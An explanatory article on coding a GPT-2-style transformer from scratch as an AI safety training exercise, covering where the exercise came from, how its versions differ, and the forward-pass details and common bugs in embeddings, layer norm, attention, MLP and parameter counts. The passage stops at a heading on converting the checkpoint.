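# Implementing a GPT-style transformer from scratch as training for AI safety research

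## What the exercise is and where it came from

Implementing a GPT-style transformer from scratch is a programming exercise in which a learner codes a small language model by hand instead of calling a finished one from a library. The model is usually GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 along with its weights, the numbers produced by training. Learners can load these weights into their own code and check whether it behaves like the original. People who want to do AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, often encounter the exercise early because bootcamps, reading lists and career guides in the field have recommended it since about 2022. Universities and programmers with no particular interest in safety teach very similar exercises.

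### What a GPT-style model does

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and most large language models still follow. Given some text, a GPT-style model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text.

Those pieces are called tokens. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with an integer. *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* (Mody, 2023) runs GPT-2's tokenizer on the sentence "Not all heroes wear capes." and gets seven integers. They stand for "Not", " all", " heroes", " wear", " cap", "es" and the full stop. The space before a word is part of its token, and "capes" is split into two tokens.

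Byte-pair encoding builds the list of possible tokens by counting. It starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats. The handout for Stanford's course on building language models, CS336 (2026), uses a toy text with "low" five times, "lower" twice, "widest" three times and "newest" six times. The pairs "es" and "st" tie at nine occurrences each, and a tie-breaking rule selects "st". The next merge makes "est". After six merges, "newest" is two tokens, "ne" and "west", a split that doesn't match the word's meaningful parts, "new" and "est". For GPT-2, OpenAI ran 50,000 merges and added one special marker for the end of a document, which gives 256 + 50,000 + 1 = 50,257 tokens.

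The model takes the integers and, in one forward pass, computes 50,257 logits at every position in the text. Each logit is a raw score for one token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits at each position into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The probabilities are all positive and add up to one. The scores at the fifth position depend only on the first five tokens and predict the sixth.

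To generate text, a program uses the probabilities at the last position to pick a token, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again, repeating these steps for each new token. It can always pick the most likely token, which gives the same continuation every time, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the random draws pick less likely tokens.

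The model turns the integers into logits using only arithmetic with its weights. GPT-2 small, the smallest version OpenAI published, has about 124 million weights. Nearly a third are in a single table that holds 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens.

Training sets the weights, which start out random, as does the model's output. If each word in "not all heroes wear capes" is one token, the text gives the model four next tokens to predict, starting with "all" after "not" and "heroes" after "not all". The training program runs the model, finds the probability p it gave each correct next token, and averages −ln p over the four predictions. This average, called the cross-entropy loss, is zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as those probabilities approach zero. The program then uses backpropagation to work out which way a small change to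 each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and moves on to the next text. Nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the correct next tokens.

Running a trained model, which practitioners call inference, doesn't change its weights. It also takes far less computation than training. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on 300 billion tokens, whereas a laptop can run GPT-2 small.

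### The three steps

In the fullest form of the exercise, a learner writes the model, loads GPT-2's weights into it, and trains a small model. A 2026 study guide, arena-in-12-weeks' *Transformers from scratch*, presents these steps in that order.

Writing the model means coding the whole forward pass, from the integers to the logits. With random weights, the finished code produces gibberish even if it is correct, so the output tells the learner little about whether there are mistakes. To check the code, the learner copies OpenAI's published weights into the matching places in the model and compares its logits with those of a reference implementation, a version of GPT-2 already known to be correct. If the logits agree, the code is a working GPT-2.

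For the training step, the learner trains a separate, much smaller model from random weights, because training GPT-2 itself costs more than most beginners want to spend. This step also requires a loss, a method for updating the weights, and a supply of training text, which inference doesn't need.

### How the advice took hold in AI safety

The safety version goes back to the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), a three-week course for about 20 people. ("Alignment" is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.) Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, two Berkeley organisations that work on AI safety and the community around it, invited applications in November 2021. The plan for the second week was to "reconstruct GPT2, BERT from scratch". BERT is a transformer, released by Google in 2018, that fills in missing words rather than continuing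 a text. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Ned Ruggeri designed the curriculum. Ruggeri had co-founded App Academy, a coding school that Shlegeris had attended.

The course ran in January 2022 with 28 participants. In May, while recruiting for a second round, Redwood Research published the schedule that the first had roughly followed. Writing a model and then loading trained weights into it was part of the course from the start. Participants did this with ResNet, a network for recognising images, and with BERT. For GPT-2, the schedule lists implementing the model and a search method for generating text, fine-tuning GPT-2 (training it further) on a particular body of text, and trying interpretability techniques on it. It does not list loading OpenAI's weights into the participants' own GPT-2. They must have had trained weights in some form, since there is little point in fine-tuning a random model,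 but they could have used a library's copy.

Shlegeris preferred small implementations to reading papers or trying to replicate whole ones at once, because he thought the faster feedback helped people learn much faster. In the organisers' survey, many participants were surprised by how much they liked implementing things and by how little of the main curriculum concerned alignment. Shlegeris argued that alignment research on machine-learning systems mostly takes the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so one may as well study the systems directly. Nearly everyone who recommends the exercise to future safety researchers relies on some form of that premise.

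Redwood Research held a second bootcamp in August 2022, has no plans for a third, and shares the curriculum on request. People who wanted to study alone could use a public deep learning curriculum that Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, had posted by then. It is built around papers and exercises, and its first topic is transformers. In *Replicating Decoder-only Transformer by using William Shakespeare Corpus*, Wang reports spending about 20 hours on that topic's exercise, which ended in a small model trained on Shakespeare without using OpenAI's weights.

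Without published weights, a learner needs another way to find mistakes. Chang, who also worked from Hilton's curriculum, tested the model by training it on sequences of 16 random integers between 0 and 99 in which the second half mirrors the first. Each sequence gives 15 predictions. The first 7 are of random numbers that no model can predict, but a correct model should predict the other 8 perfectly. An untrained model should therefore have a loss near ln 100 ≈ 4.6, and a trained one should settle at 7/15 of that, about 2.149, as Chang's did. If the code had let the model use later tokens, the loss would have dropped below 2.149, the lowest a model can reach using only earlier tokens.

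By the end of 2022, people were using the exercise to measure skill as well as teach it. Gabriel Mukobi had written *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, a guide that marks a beginner's progress in levels, as role-playing games do. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, pointed to Mukobi's and Hilton's curricula and proposed that people build a transformer to find out whether they were ready to apply for alignment jobs. He gave rough times for each part. He and his girlfriend had tried it first, under their own rules. They could not look at anyone's transformer code until they had attempted a part themselves, but they could use the ready-made linear, embedding and layer-norm layers in PyTorch, the Python library most researchers use to build neural networks. They could also replace one of their own components with PyTorch's version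 once they had shown that the two gave the same output.

The same year, Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations, wrote a guide to what beginners in that field need to know. The current version, Nanda and Smith's *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, sends the reader to a template notebook with gaps to fill, tests, and a rule against copying and pasting. Whoever finishes has a working GPT-2 and, they write, can "basically fully understand the transformer architecture". An earlier version made the same claim about coding a tiny GPT-2 and training it. Dropping the training is defensible if the goal is only to understand the architecture, because the forward pass contains all of it. But two people who followed the guide a few months apart could have done quite different work.

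ARENA, a London programme that trains engineers for alignment research, combined these strands. In the report on its second round, ARENA names Hilton's curriculum and Redwood's bootcamp as its sources. The programme's eight-day chapter on transformers and interpretability opens with building a transformer, and much of the rest comes from Nanda's material. The opening unit, chapter 1.1 in the public notebooks, includes all three steps and is the one readers of arena-in-12-weeks work through.

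Teachers shorten the exercise as needed. David Quarel, an ARENA teaching assistant, fitted the chapter into a one-day workshop, *Build Your Own GPT-2*, with up to eight hours of preparation. The workshop is advertised as hiding nothing except the tokenizer, which participants take as given. They also don't train the model. Nanda still recommends coding a transformer from scratch in his 2025 advice to newcomers, as part of an introductory stage that he says should take at most a month.

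### The same exercise outside AI safety

Programmers were doing much the same thing before MLAB. In 2020 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote *minGPT*, a PyTorch version of GPT compact enough to read in one sitting. Its example projects train small models to add numbers, sort them, or imitate a text one character at a time, and a separate notebook loads OpenAI's GPT-2 weights and generates text. In July 2022 Karpathy moved the loading code into its own function and added tests. Because minGPT already includes finished code for all three steps, readers have no gaps to fill and learn by taking the code apart or trying to rewrite it from memory.

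Karpathy followed minGPT with nanoGPT, a faster rewrite, and a long video in which he types out a GPT line by line. In 2026 he released the still smaller microgpt. University teachers have used some of this material. Whitney's *Doc 10 Attention, GPT Model, Training* (2025), from San Diego State University, lists minGPT and nanoGPT as toy models for teaching. For *Homework 1* (2025), from the Institute of Computer Science at the University of Tartu, students watch Karpathy's video, note what confused them, and answer questions such as why attention divides its scores by a factor that depends on the size of the head. They don't have to write a model.

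Jay Mody's 60-line implementation, published in January 2023, aims for the least code that will run, in contrast to Karpathy's. The model uses only NumPy, a library for arithmetic on arrays. Mody supplies the tokenizer and a loader for OpenAI's weights, has the reader delete the file that contains the model, and rebuilds it with them. The finished model uses OpenAI's weights to generate text. Mody only sketches training and leaves the function that should compute the gradients unimplemented. He acknowledges that the architecture is only a small part of what makes today's language models what they are.

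Sebastian Raschka's book *Build a Large Language Model (from Scratch)*, published in 2024, gives the most gradual explanation of these treatments. Raschka prints and explains all the code, trains the model on a short story, and then loads OpenAI's weights into it. Slides from SDSU follow his fourth chapter closely, including the settings for the 124-million-parameter model. Some readers continue the work long after finishing the book. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) compared models he had trained himself with OpenAI's. He fine-tuned them all to follow instructions and had a current AI model grade the answers. OpenAI's medium-sized GPT-2 came first, and it did so again after he fixed a bug in his test script and reran everything.

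The most demanding version is Stanford's CS336. Its staff compare it to operating-systems courses in which students write a whole operating system, and warn that students will write at least ten times as much code as in other classes. The first assignment ran for 16 days in spring 2026. Students write the tokenizer, the model, the loss, the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) and the training loop. Then they train models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and post their results on a leaderboard. They don't need special hardware, since the staff's solution takes under five minutes on a recent high-end Apple laptop to train a model that writes passable children's stories. New York University has adapted the assignment, with permission, as *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 1* (2026).

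### What "from scratch" covers

| Version | Off limits | Supplied | The learner writes | GPT-2's weights | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB, in the schedule from Redwood Research | No rule listed | Teaching staff, a programming partner | ResNet, BERT, GPT-2 | Not listed (BERT's are) | Fine-tuning of BERT and GPT-2 |
| Hilton's first topic, as done by Wang and Chang | No rule reported | Papers and questions | A small GPT-style model and its training code | No | Yes, on Shakespeare |
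| Hobbhahn's challenge | Others' transformer code, until after a first attempt | PyTorch's linear, embedding and layer-norm layers | Attention, then a classifier, BERT or GPT | No | Yes, on small datasets |
| Nanda and Smith | Copying and pasting | Template, tests, videos | GPT-2's forward pass | Yes, in the tests | Optional |
| ARENA 1.1, in the outline from arena-in-12-weeks | No rule listed | Notebook with exercises and solutions | GPT-2, then a smaller model | Yes | Yes |
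| Mody | Everything but NumPy, in the model itself | Tokenizer, weight loader, worked solution | GPT-2's forward pass | Yes | No |
| Raschka's book | Nothing | All the code, with explanations | The same code, typed along | Yes | Yes, on a short story |
| CS336 | Nearly all of PyTorch's layers, functions and optimizers; existing code; AI-written code | Tests, datasets, handout | Tokenizer, model, loss, optimizer, training loop | No | Yes, on TinyStories and OpenWebText |

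The rules differ most on ready-made parts. CS336 bans PyTorch's layers (torch.nn), the matching functions (torch.nn.functional) and its optimizers (torch.optim), except for a wrapper that marks an array as trainable, some containers for holding layers, and an empty base class for optimizers. Students who are unsure about a function should ask themselves whether it "compromises the 'from-scratch' ethos of the assignment". Under Hobbhahn's rules a linear layer is one line that calls PyTorch, while a Stanford student has to create the matrix, choose its random starting values and write the multiplication. None of that is difficult, but people who only call the library never think about details like the starting values.

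The versions also differ in how learners check their code. Those who load GPT-2's weights can compare their model's outputs with the original's, number for number. Stanford's students have no such reference for the finished model, so they rely on the staff's tests for each component and on whether the loss falls. Because Mody's tutorial and Quarel's workshop rely on published weights alone, a learner can finish either one with a fluent GPT-2 without ever having seen a model being trained.

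No version of the exercise on the list has people write everything themselves. Even at Stanford, students use PyTorch for backpropagation. Only the MLAB participants had to build it themselves, in a simplified copy of PyTorch during their first week. Every hands-on version requires writing attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens, so a person who has "built GPT-2 from scratch" has almost certainly written an attention layer. Whether they have also trained a model, written a tokenizer or matched OpenAI's logits depends on whose instructions they followed.

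## Writing the forward pass

GPT-2's forward pass takes only 60 lines of Python in Mody's *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* and fewer than 250 lines of R in Keydana's *GPT-2 from scratch with torch* (2023). Nearly every line multiplies, adds or rearranges arrays of numbers, so much of the work is keeping track of each array's shape, meaning its length along each axis.

The sizes in GPT-2 small are fixed. The input can be at most 1,024 tokens long. Each token position has a vector of 768 numbers. There are 12 layers, and each has 12 attention heads that work with 64 numbers apiece (12 × 64 = 768) and an MLP that is 3,072 numbers wide. For a text of n tokens, the input is n integers and the output is an n × 50,257 array of logits. In between, the code carries an n × 768 array called the residual stream, which starts as the embeddings and which every layer adds to. In outline:

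```
x = W_E[tokens] + W_P[0 ... n-1]
for each of the 12 layers:
    x = x + attention(layer_norm_1(x))
    x = x + mlp(layer_norm_2(x))
logits = layer_norm_f(x) · transpose(W_E)
```

Real code usually has a leading batch axis so that it can process several texts at once. The formulas below leave it out.

### Token and position embeddings

The first line replaces each integer with a vector. W_E is a table of 50,257 rows and 768 columns, and token number i gets row i. The integers are arbitrary labels, so calculating with them directly would imply false relationships between tokens. In Mody's example, if "Apple" is token 5 and "Table" is token 10, a table is worth two apples. Looking up row i gives the same result as multiplying the table by a vector that has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, so training can adjust the table like any other matrix of weights.

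A second table, W_P, has 1,024 rows, one for each position. The code adds row 0 to the first token's vector, row 1 to the second's, and so on. The result is x, with shape n × 768.

Attention needs position embeddings because it has no other direct information about order. Stanford's *CS 224N Winter 2026 Assignment 3* (2026), from a course on language processing, asks students to prove that in a layer without a causal mask, shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. The mask breaks part of that symmetry, since a later token can use more of the text than an earlier one. But even with the mask, a one-layer model without position embeddings would give the full stop after "dog bites man" the same output as the full stop after "man bites dog".

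The usual mistake is to index the position table incorrectly. Using token numbers instead of positions tends to crash at once, because most token numbers are above 1,023, but looping over the wrong axis doesn't. In *Implementing a Transformer from scratch in PyTorch*, a learner who built the original 2017 encoder-decoder transformer describes passing a 1 × 100 array to the position code, which looped over the axis of length 1 instead of the 100 positions. The learner logged an hour and a half for finding and fixing this.

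The table can also be partly untrained. A text of n tokens uses only the first n rows, as LP notes in *Understand Transformers through Tensor Shapes*, a walkthrough based on ARENA's code. If no training text is 1,024 tokens long, the last rows keep their random starting values, and the model will use them when someone gives it a longer input.

### Layer norm

Layer norm rescales the vector at each position before attention or the MLP uses it. For a vector x of 768 numbers with mean μ and variance σ²,

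LN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where ε is 0.00001 and prevents division by zero. γ and β are vectors of 768 weights each, which multiply and shift the result number by number. The shape stays n × 768. With γ at 1 and β at 0, the vector (2, 2, 3) becomes about (−0.707, −0.707, 1.414).

GPT-2's layer norm takes the mean of the 768 numbers at each position separately, so a token's neighbours have no effect on its layer norm. Learners are often unsure which numbers go into the mean. In *Layer normalization details in GPT-2*, a question on a data science forum, rampatowl complained that "the papers skim over the details" and asked about contexts full of very negative words, such as "war violence hate fear", which would be a problem if GPT-2 averaged over the words. rampatowl also asked whether GPT-2 uses the optional γ and β, which it does.

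A smaller mistake is to use PyTorch's default variance, which divides by one less than the number of values, as statisticians do when estimating a variance from a sample. GPT-2 divides by the full number, so LP's code turns this correction off. On (2, 2, 3) the error is obvious because the default gives (−0.577, −0.577, 1.155). On 768 numbers it makes the normalised values only 0.07% too small, which no one would notice from the generated text.

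### Causal attention

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each head makes three vectors of 64 numbers for every token. The query stands for what the position is looking for, the key for what it offers to others, and the value is the content it passes on. The names are loose descriptions of something training works out for itself, but the arithmetic is exact:

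- q = xW_Q + b_Q, k = xW_K + b_K, v = xW_V + b_V. Each W is 768 × 64 and each result is n × 64.
- S = q · transpose(k) / √64, an n × n array. The number in row i and column j scores how well the query at position i matches the key at position j.
- A = softmax of each row of S, after the causal mask. This is also n × n.
- z = Av, which is n × 64. Each position gets a weighted average of the values.
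- The head's output is zW_O, where W_O is 64 × 768, so the result is n × 768 again. The layer adds up the outputs of its 12 heads and one bias vector of 768 numbers.

The x here is the residual stream after layer norm, and every head uses all 768 of its numbers. *Implementing a Transformer from scratch in PyTorch* describes an early misunderstanding in which the embedding was split among the heads. With a width of 512 and 8 heads, the first head got the first 64 numbers, the second got the next 64, and so on. Code written this way runs and can be trained, but in GPT-2 it would shrink each head's W_Q from 768 × 64 to 64 × 64, so the error would show up when someone tried to load OpenAI's weights.

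#### One row by hand

Suppose a text has three tokens and a toy head uses vectors of 4 numbers instead of 64. The third token's query has dot products of 2, 0 and 1 with the keys of the first, second and third tokens. Dividing these by the square root of 4 gives scores of 1, 0 and 0.5. Softmax raises e to each score, giving 2.718, 1 and 1.649, which add up to 5.367. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, which add up to 1.01 because of rounding. The third token's output is 0.51 times the first token's value vector, plus 0.19 times the second's, plus 0.31 times its own.

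If the learner forgets to divide by 2, the exponentials are 7.389, 1 and 2.718, and the weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. These weights are more lopsided than the correct ones, but they still add up to 1 and come in the same order, so nothing looks wrong.

In GPT-2 the effect is much larger. The dot product of two vectors of d random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has a variance of d, so its typical size is √d, or 8 for a head of 64 numbers. Without the division, scores of 1, 0 and 0.5 would be 8, 0 and 4, and softmax would put 98% of the weight on the first token.

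The division also has to come before the softmax. In LP's formula, √d_k is outside the softmax, although the code further down is correct. Coding the formula as printed would give toy weights of 0.33, 0.05 and 0.12, which add up to a half instead of 1. In GPT-2, the weights would add up to an eighth.

#### The causal mask

The third token is the last, so it can use the whole text. Suppose the second token's scaled scores are also 1, 0 and 0.5. The third score belongs to a later token, which the second token must not use, so the code replaces that score with −∞, or a huge negative number, before the softmax. Its exponential is then zero, leaving only 2.718 and 1, so the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weights are always 1, 0 and 0.

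Several mistakes produce a causal mask that only partly works. If the code applies softmax first and then sets the third weight to zero, the second token's weights are 0.51, 0.19 and 0, which add up to only 0.69. Worse, the later token still affects the other two weights, because its score contributed to the softmax denominator. If the code sets the third score to 0 instead of −∞, its exponential is 1 and the later token gets 21% of the weight.

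If the mask is one column too wide, it also covers each token's own position and hides every score in the first row. If the masked scores are set to −∞, softmax returns "not a number" for that row, which spreads through the model and is hard to miss. Mody uses −10¹⁰ to avoid this, but then all the scores in the first row are equal, and softmax divides the weight evenly over the whole text, including later tokens. −∞ is better for a learner, at least until the mask is known to be correct, because it makes the mistake visible.

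Softmax along the wrong axis is harder to notice, because the score array is square and keeps its shape either way. Suppose a text has two tokens, the first token's score with itself is 1, and the second token's scores are 1 and 0. Softmax along the rows gives (1, 0) and (0.73, 0.27). Softmax along the columns gives (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), so the second token's weights add up to 1.5. With this mistake, the last token's weight on itself is always 1, because the mask leaves no other number in its column. The first token's weight on itself also depends on the second token's query, so information from later tokens reaches earlier ones even though the mask is correct. A one-line check that each row of weights adds up to 1 catches the mistake.

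The learner who misread the heads also trained the model for a while without a mask, then generated text with one. They spent hours on the text-generating code before finding the mismatch. They wrote that debugging was so hard because "I implemented what I understood correctly, but what I understood was wrong".

### Twelve heads at once, and why tutorials insist on einops

One head could in principle average the values of two tokens by using a query that matches both keys equally. The Stanford assignment has students work out why this is fragile. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so if one key happens to be longer than usual, the output shifts towards one token. Two heads that each match one key don't have this problem, because their outputs are added after each softmax.

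Mody's code loops over the heads one at a time, which is easy to follow but slow. Most implementations compute all 12 together. OpenAI's weights already store the query, key and value matrices for all the heads side by side in one 768 × 2,304 array. Multiplying the input by this array gives an n × 2,304 result, which the code splits into three n × 768 arrays. In the query array, the first 64 numbers of each row belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on.

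The code now needs an array of shape 12 × n × 64, so that each head has its own n × 64 block. A reshape first cuts each row of 768 into 12 pieces of 64, which gives n × 12 × 64. A transpose then swaps the first two axes. A University of Illinois assignment and Keydana's code both use this order.

A single reshape straight to 12 × n × 64 also runs and gives the right shape, but the contents are wrong. Reshaping keeps the numbers in their stored order and only changes where they are divided. Keydana's example prompt has 24 tokens, so the first head's block would hold the first 24 × 64 = 1,536 numbers, which are the complete vectors of the first two tokens, split into 24 pieces. The twelfth head would get tokens 23 and 24. When the code rejoined the heads in the normal way, the first position would receive information about token 23. The causal mask can't prevent this, because it compares only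 row numbers, regardless of which token each row came from.

If the code leaves out the transpose altogether, the array stays n × 12 × 64, and the multiplication that should compare tokens instead compares the 12 heads at each token with each other, giving n × 12 × 12 scores. A fixed n × n mask would usually cause an error here. But LP's mask function, like many others, takes its size from the score array, so it would build a 12 × 12 mask and raise no error. The output has the expected n × 768 shape, but no token has received information from any other.

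Einsum and einops make both mistakes harder by giving the axes names. Einsum is a function that multiplies arrays according to a pattern, and einops is a library for rearranging them. A learner can write the score calculation as

```
q h d, k h d -> h q k
```

where q is the query position, k the key position, h the head and d the number within the head. Einsum lines up the axes that share a name and adds up over any name that is missing after the arrow, in this case d. It takes care of the transposes. For splitting the heads, einops accepts the pattern `n (h d) -> h n d`, which says that each row of 768 consists of h groups of d numbers. The Stanford course recommends einops, along with checks on array shapes and a tool for writing the expected shape next to each variable, as a way to write "less buggy code". LP goes further and argues that anyone who can follow a vector from 768 numbers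 to 64 and back has a good grasp of the transformer.

Named axes help with layout mistakes, but only when the names are right. `n (d h)` is as legal as `n (h d)`, but it gives the first head numbers 1, 13, 25 and so on instead of the first 64. A model trained from scratch would learn to use that layout, whereas one with OpenAI's weights would compute wrong values in every layer. Named axes also don't catch a softmax along the wrong axis, a missing division or a misplaced layer norm, because all three produce valid shapes.

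Some interpretability tutorials, including *Building GPT-2 From Scratch*, instead store a separate matrix for each head. This gives the same results and is convenient for studying heads one by one.

### The MLP and the two GELUs

The MLP processes each position without reference to the others:

MLP(x) = GELU(xW_in + b_in) · W_out + b_out

W_in is 768 × 3,072 and W_out is 3,072 × 768, so the MLP expands each vector to four times its width and then shrinks it back. In between, the code applies the GELU function to each of the 3,072 numbers, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Without GELU, the two matrices could be replaced by their product, a single 768 × 768 matrix.

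There are two versions of GELU. The exact one is x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GPT-2 uses an approximation:

GELU(x) ≈ 0.5x · (1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (x + 0.044715x³)))

GPT-2's published weights were trained with the tanh approximation of GELU, which is `nn.GELU(approximate="tanh")` in PyTorch. The default, `nn.GELU()`, uses the exact formula and so doesn't match GPT-2. The two versions never differ by more than about 0.0005. At x = 1, the approximation gives 0.84119 and the exact formula gives 0.84134.

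*Building GPT-2 From Scratch* tests most of the model's parts as it goes, but never tests the MLP on its own. Its layer norm, embeddings and attention match a reference implementation on 100% of values. The code cell under the MLP, however, runs the attention class again, presumably because of a copy-and-paste error. The finished model writes fluent text, and the post then runs the reference model starting from that text, so the two outputs aren't a fair comparison. Even a fair one might have missed an error of 0.0005 inside the MLP, because an error that small rarely changes which token ranks highest.

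This difference hardly matters for generating text. But it is a nuisance for someone who wants to compare activations with the original to several decimal places, and it can take an afternoon to find because every part of the code looks like the textbook formula.

### Residual additions and the place of layer norm

Each layer updates the residual stream x twice, first with x = x + attention(LN₁(x)) and then with x = x + MLP(LN₂(x)). The order matters because the MLP's input includes what attention added. Both terms in each addition are n × 768, so swapping the two steps or forgetting the "x +" doesn't cause a shape error. Without the "x +", each layer replaces the stream instead of adding to it.

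The most common error is putting layer norm in the wrong place, partly because the literature is confusing. In the original transformer and the first GPT, layer norm comes after the addition: x = LN(x + attention(x)). *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), which introduced GPT-2, moved it to the input of each sub-block but mentions the change in only one sentence. Keydana's tutorial reproduces the diagram from the first GPT paper, where layer norm follows attention, and describes it as still valid for GPT-2, although the tutorial's code correctly puts layer norm first. A model built from the diagram has exactly the same parameters as GPT-2, so OpenAI's weights load without an error, but the output is wrong.

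A partly correct version has `x = LN(x)` on one line and `x = x + attention(x)` on the next. Attention gets the right input, but the first line has overwritten the original residual stream, so the second line adds attention's output to the normalised vector instead.

*GPT-2 implementation*, a learner's notes on one of Karpathy's videos, records the change and describes the reason for it as unclear. The usual explanation is that putting layer norm inside the branch makes deep models easier to train, because the residual stream then runs from the embeddings to the last layer through additions alone, and gradients flow back the same way. This has no bearing on whether a finished forward pass is correct, which may be why people who only want to run GPT-2 find the choice arbitrary.

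GPT-2 has one more layer norm after the twelfth and final layer, because the layers never normalise the residual stream itself. Radford and colleagues place this norm "after the final self-attention block". "Block" here means the whole layer, so the norm goes after the last MLP, not between the last attention step and that MLP.

### The unembedding

The last step turns each vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. GPT-2 reuses the token embedding matrix for this instead of learning a separate one, which is called weight tying. The computation is logits = LN_f(x) · transpose(W_E), an n × 768 matrix times a 768 × 50,257 matrix, with no bias. The logit for a token is therefore the dot product of the final normalized vector with that token's embedding.

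A frequent mistake is to end the forward pass with a softmax, since the model is supposed to produce probabilities. This makes no difference when the learner only picks the most likely token, because softmax keeps the order, but it does a lot of damage in training. PyTorch's cross-entropy function applies its own softmax, so it treats the model's probabilities as logits. Even if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, the second softmax would receive one score of 1 and 50,256 scores of 0, and the loss would be ln(50,256 + e) − 1, or about 9.8. An untrained model that spreads its guesses evenly has a loss of 10.8. A learner with this bug sees the loss fall slightly and then stop, and may spend days adjusting the learning rate.

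A learner who writes a softmax, as attention requires, should first subtract the largest score from every score. This doesn't change the result, since it divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. Raising e to any power above about 88 gives a number too large for the 32-bit format most code uses, and the subtraction prevents this by keeping every exponent at or below zero.

Tying the weights takes one assignment in PyTorch, but it can leave the output layer with initial weights that are too large. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32g* (2026), Thomas tied the weights of a model he was about to train and saw the loss start at about 460 instead of the usual 11. PyTorch fills embedding tables with random numbers whose standard deviation is 1, whereas a linear layer of this width starts with numbers between −0.036 and 0.036. Thomas had replaced the linear layer's weights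 with the larger embedding weights, and he attributes the high loss to the large logits that resulted.

The rest comes from the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so an untrained model's final vector still contains much of the embedding it started from. Layer norm gives that vector a length of about 28, the square root of 768, and the rows of the embedding table are about as long. The dot product of two unrelated vectors of that length is a few dozen at most, positive or negative, but the dot product of the final vector and the row it came from can reach several hundred. The model therefore assigns almost all the probability to repeating the current token. *GPT-2 implementation* reports this behaviour. Its untrained model repeated one token with tied weights and produced gibberish without them. Initialising the table with a standard deviation of 0.02, as ARENA-style code does, keeps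 the first loss near 11.

### Counting the parameters

Adding up the weights is a cheap test that a learner can do before loading anything.

| Part | Arrays | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings, also used as the output matrix | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embeddings | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Attention, per layer | 768 × 2,304 and 768 × 768, with biases of 2,304 and 768 | 2,362,368 |
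| MLP, per layer | 768 × 3,072 and 3,072 × 768, with biases of 3,072 and 768 | 4,722,432 |
| Two layer norms, per layer | four vectors of 768 | 3,072 |
| **One layer** | | **7,087,872** |
| Twelve layers | | 85,054,464 |
| Final layer norm | two vectors of 768 | 1,536 |
| **Whole model** | | **124,439,808** |

*GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an interactive page on Thomas's site, gives the same total. Attention takes up most of the explanation in tutorials but has less than a quarter of the weights, half as many as the MLPs.

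Learners often get a different parameter count, usually around 163 million. The notes in *GPT-2 implementation* report 160 million parameters where the learner expected 120 million, a difference caused by weight tying. An output matrix separate from the token embedding adds 38,597,376 parameters, for a total of 163,037,184. Chapter 4 of Raschka's book covers the same discrepancy, according to a summary from its publisher, Manning.

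The smaller differences in parameter count come from biases. Thomas's untied model has 163,009,536 parameters, 27,648 fewer than GPT-2 would have with an untied output matrix. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (2025) shows that he built it with the biases for queries, keys and values switched off, which removes 2,304 parameters from each of the 12 layers. Code in the style of ARENA's has 163,087,441 parameters because it has a separate output matrix and an output bias of 50,257 numbers that GPT-2 lacks. *Building GPT-2 From Scratch* has the same extra bias but freezes it at zero. LP tries to freeze it too, but sets the flag on the array inside the parameter instead of on the parameter itself, so PyTorch would still adjust the bias in training.

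Some published parameter counts won't match the learner's even when the learner's code is correct. *Architecture*, a set of notes on Karpathy's nanoGPT, points out that the code's counter leaves out the position embeddings. It therefore gives 123,653,376. Radford and colleagues list the smallest model at 117 million, but OpenAI later wrote in the notes to its code that the original counts "were wrong due to an error" and the right figure is 124 million.

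Checking the parameter count is a good way to find missing pieces. PyTorch doesn't register layers kept in an ordinary Python list, so it leaves them out of both the count and the saved model. The learner in *Implementing a Transformer from scratch in PyTorch* found this only after about an hour of debugging a saved model that didn't work. In GPT-2 small, the same mistake would have reduced the count to 39,385,344, which covers only the embeddings and the final layer norm. Checking the count won't reveal errors in masks, softmaxes or GELUs, because they have no parameters, or a misplaced layer norm, because it has 1,536 parameters wherever it is.

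## Loading the GPT-2 weights and checking the match

Loading OpenAI's GPT-2 weights can reveal a mistake in a forward pass within seconds on a laptop. The weights were fitted to OpenAI's arithmetic, so if the learner's code computes something else, its outputs will be different. Training a model is a slower and less conclusive test. *ChatGPT 2 From Scratch* describes how a learner trained a model the size of GPT-2 small for nearly 80 hours on two professional graphics cards, and wanted to load the official weights first to avoid spending that long on broken code. The trained model's loss on text it hadn't seen was 2.99, which the learner took as a sign that the architecture worked. The loss is some evidence of that, but a model with a small mistake might have done about as well, because training fits the weights to whatever arithmetic the code performs.

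### Converting the checkpoint

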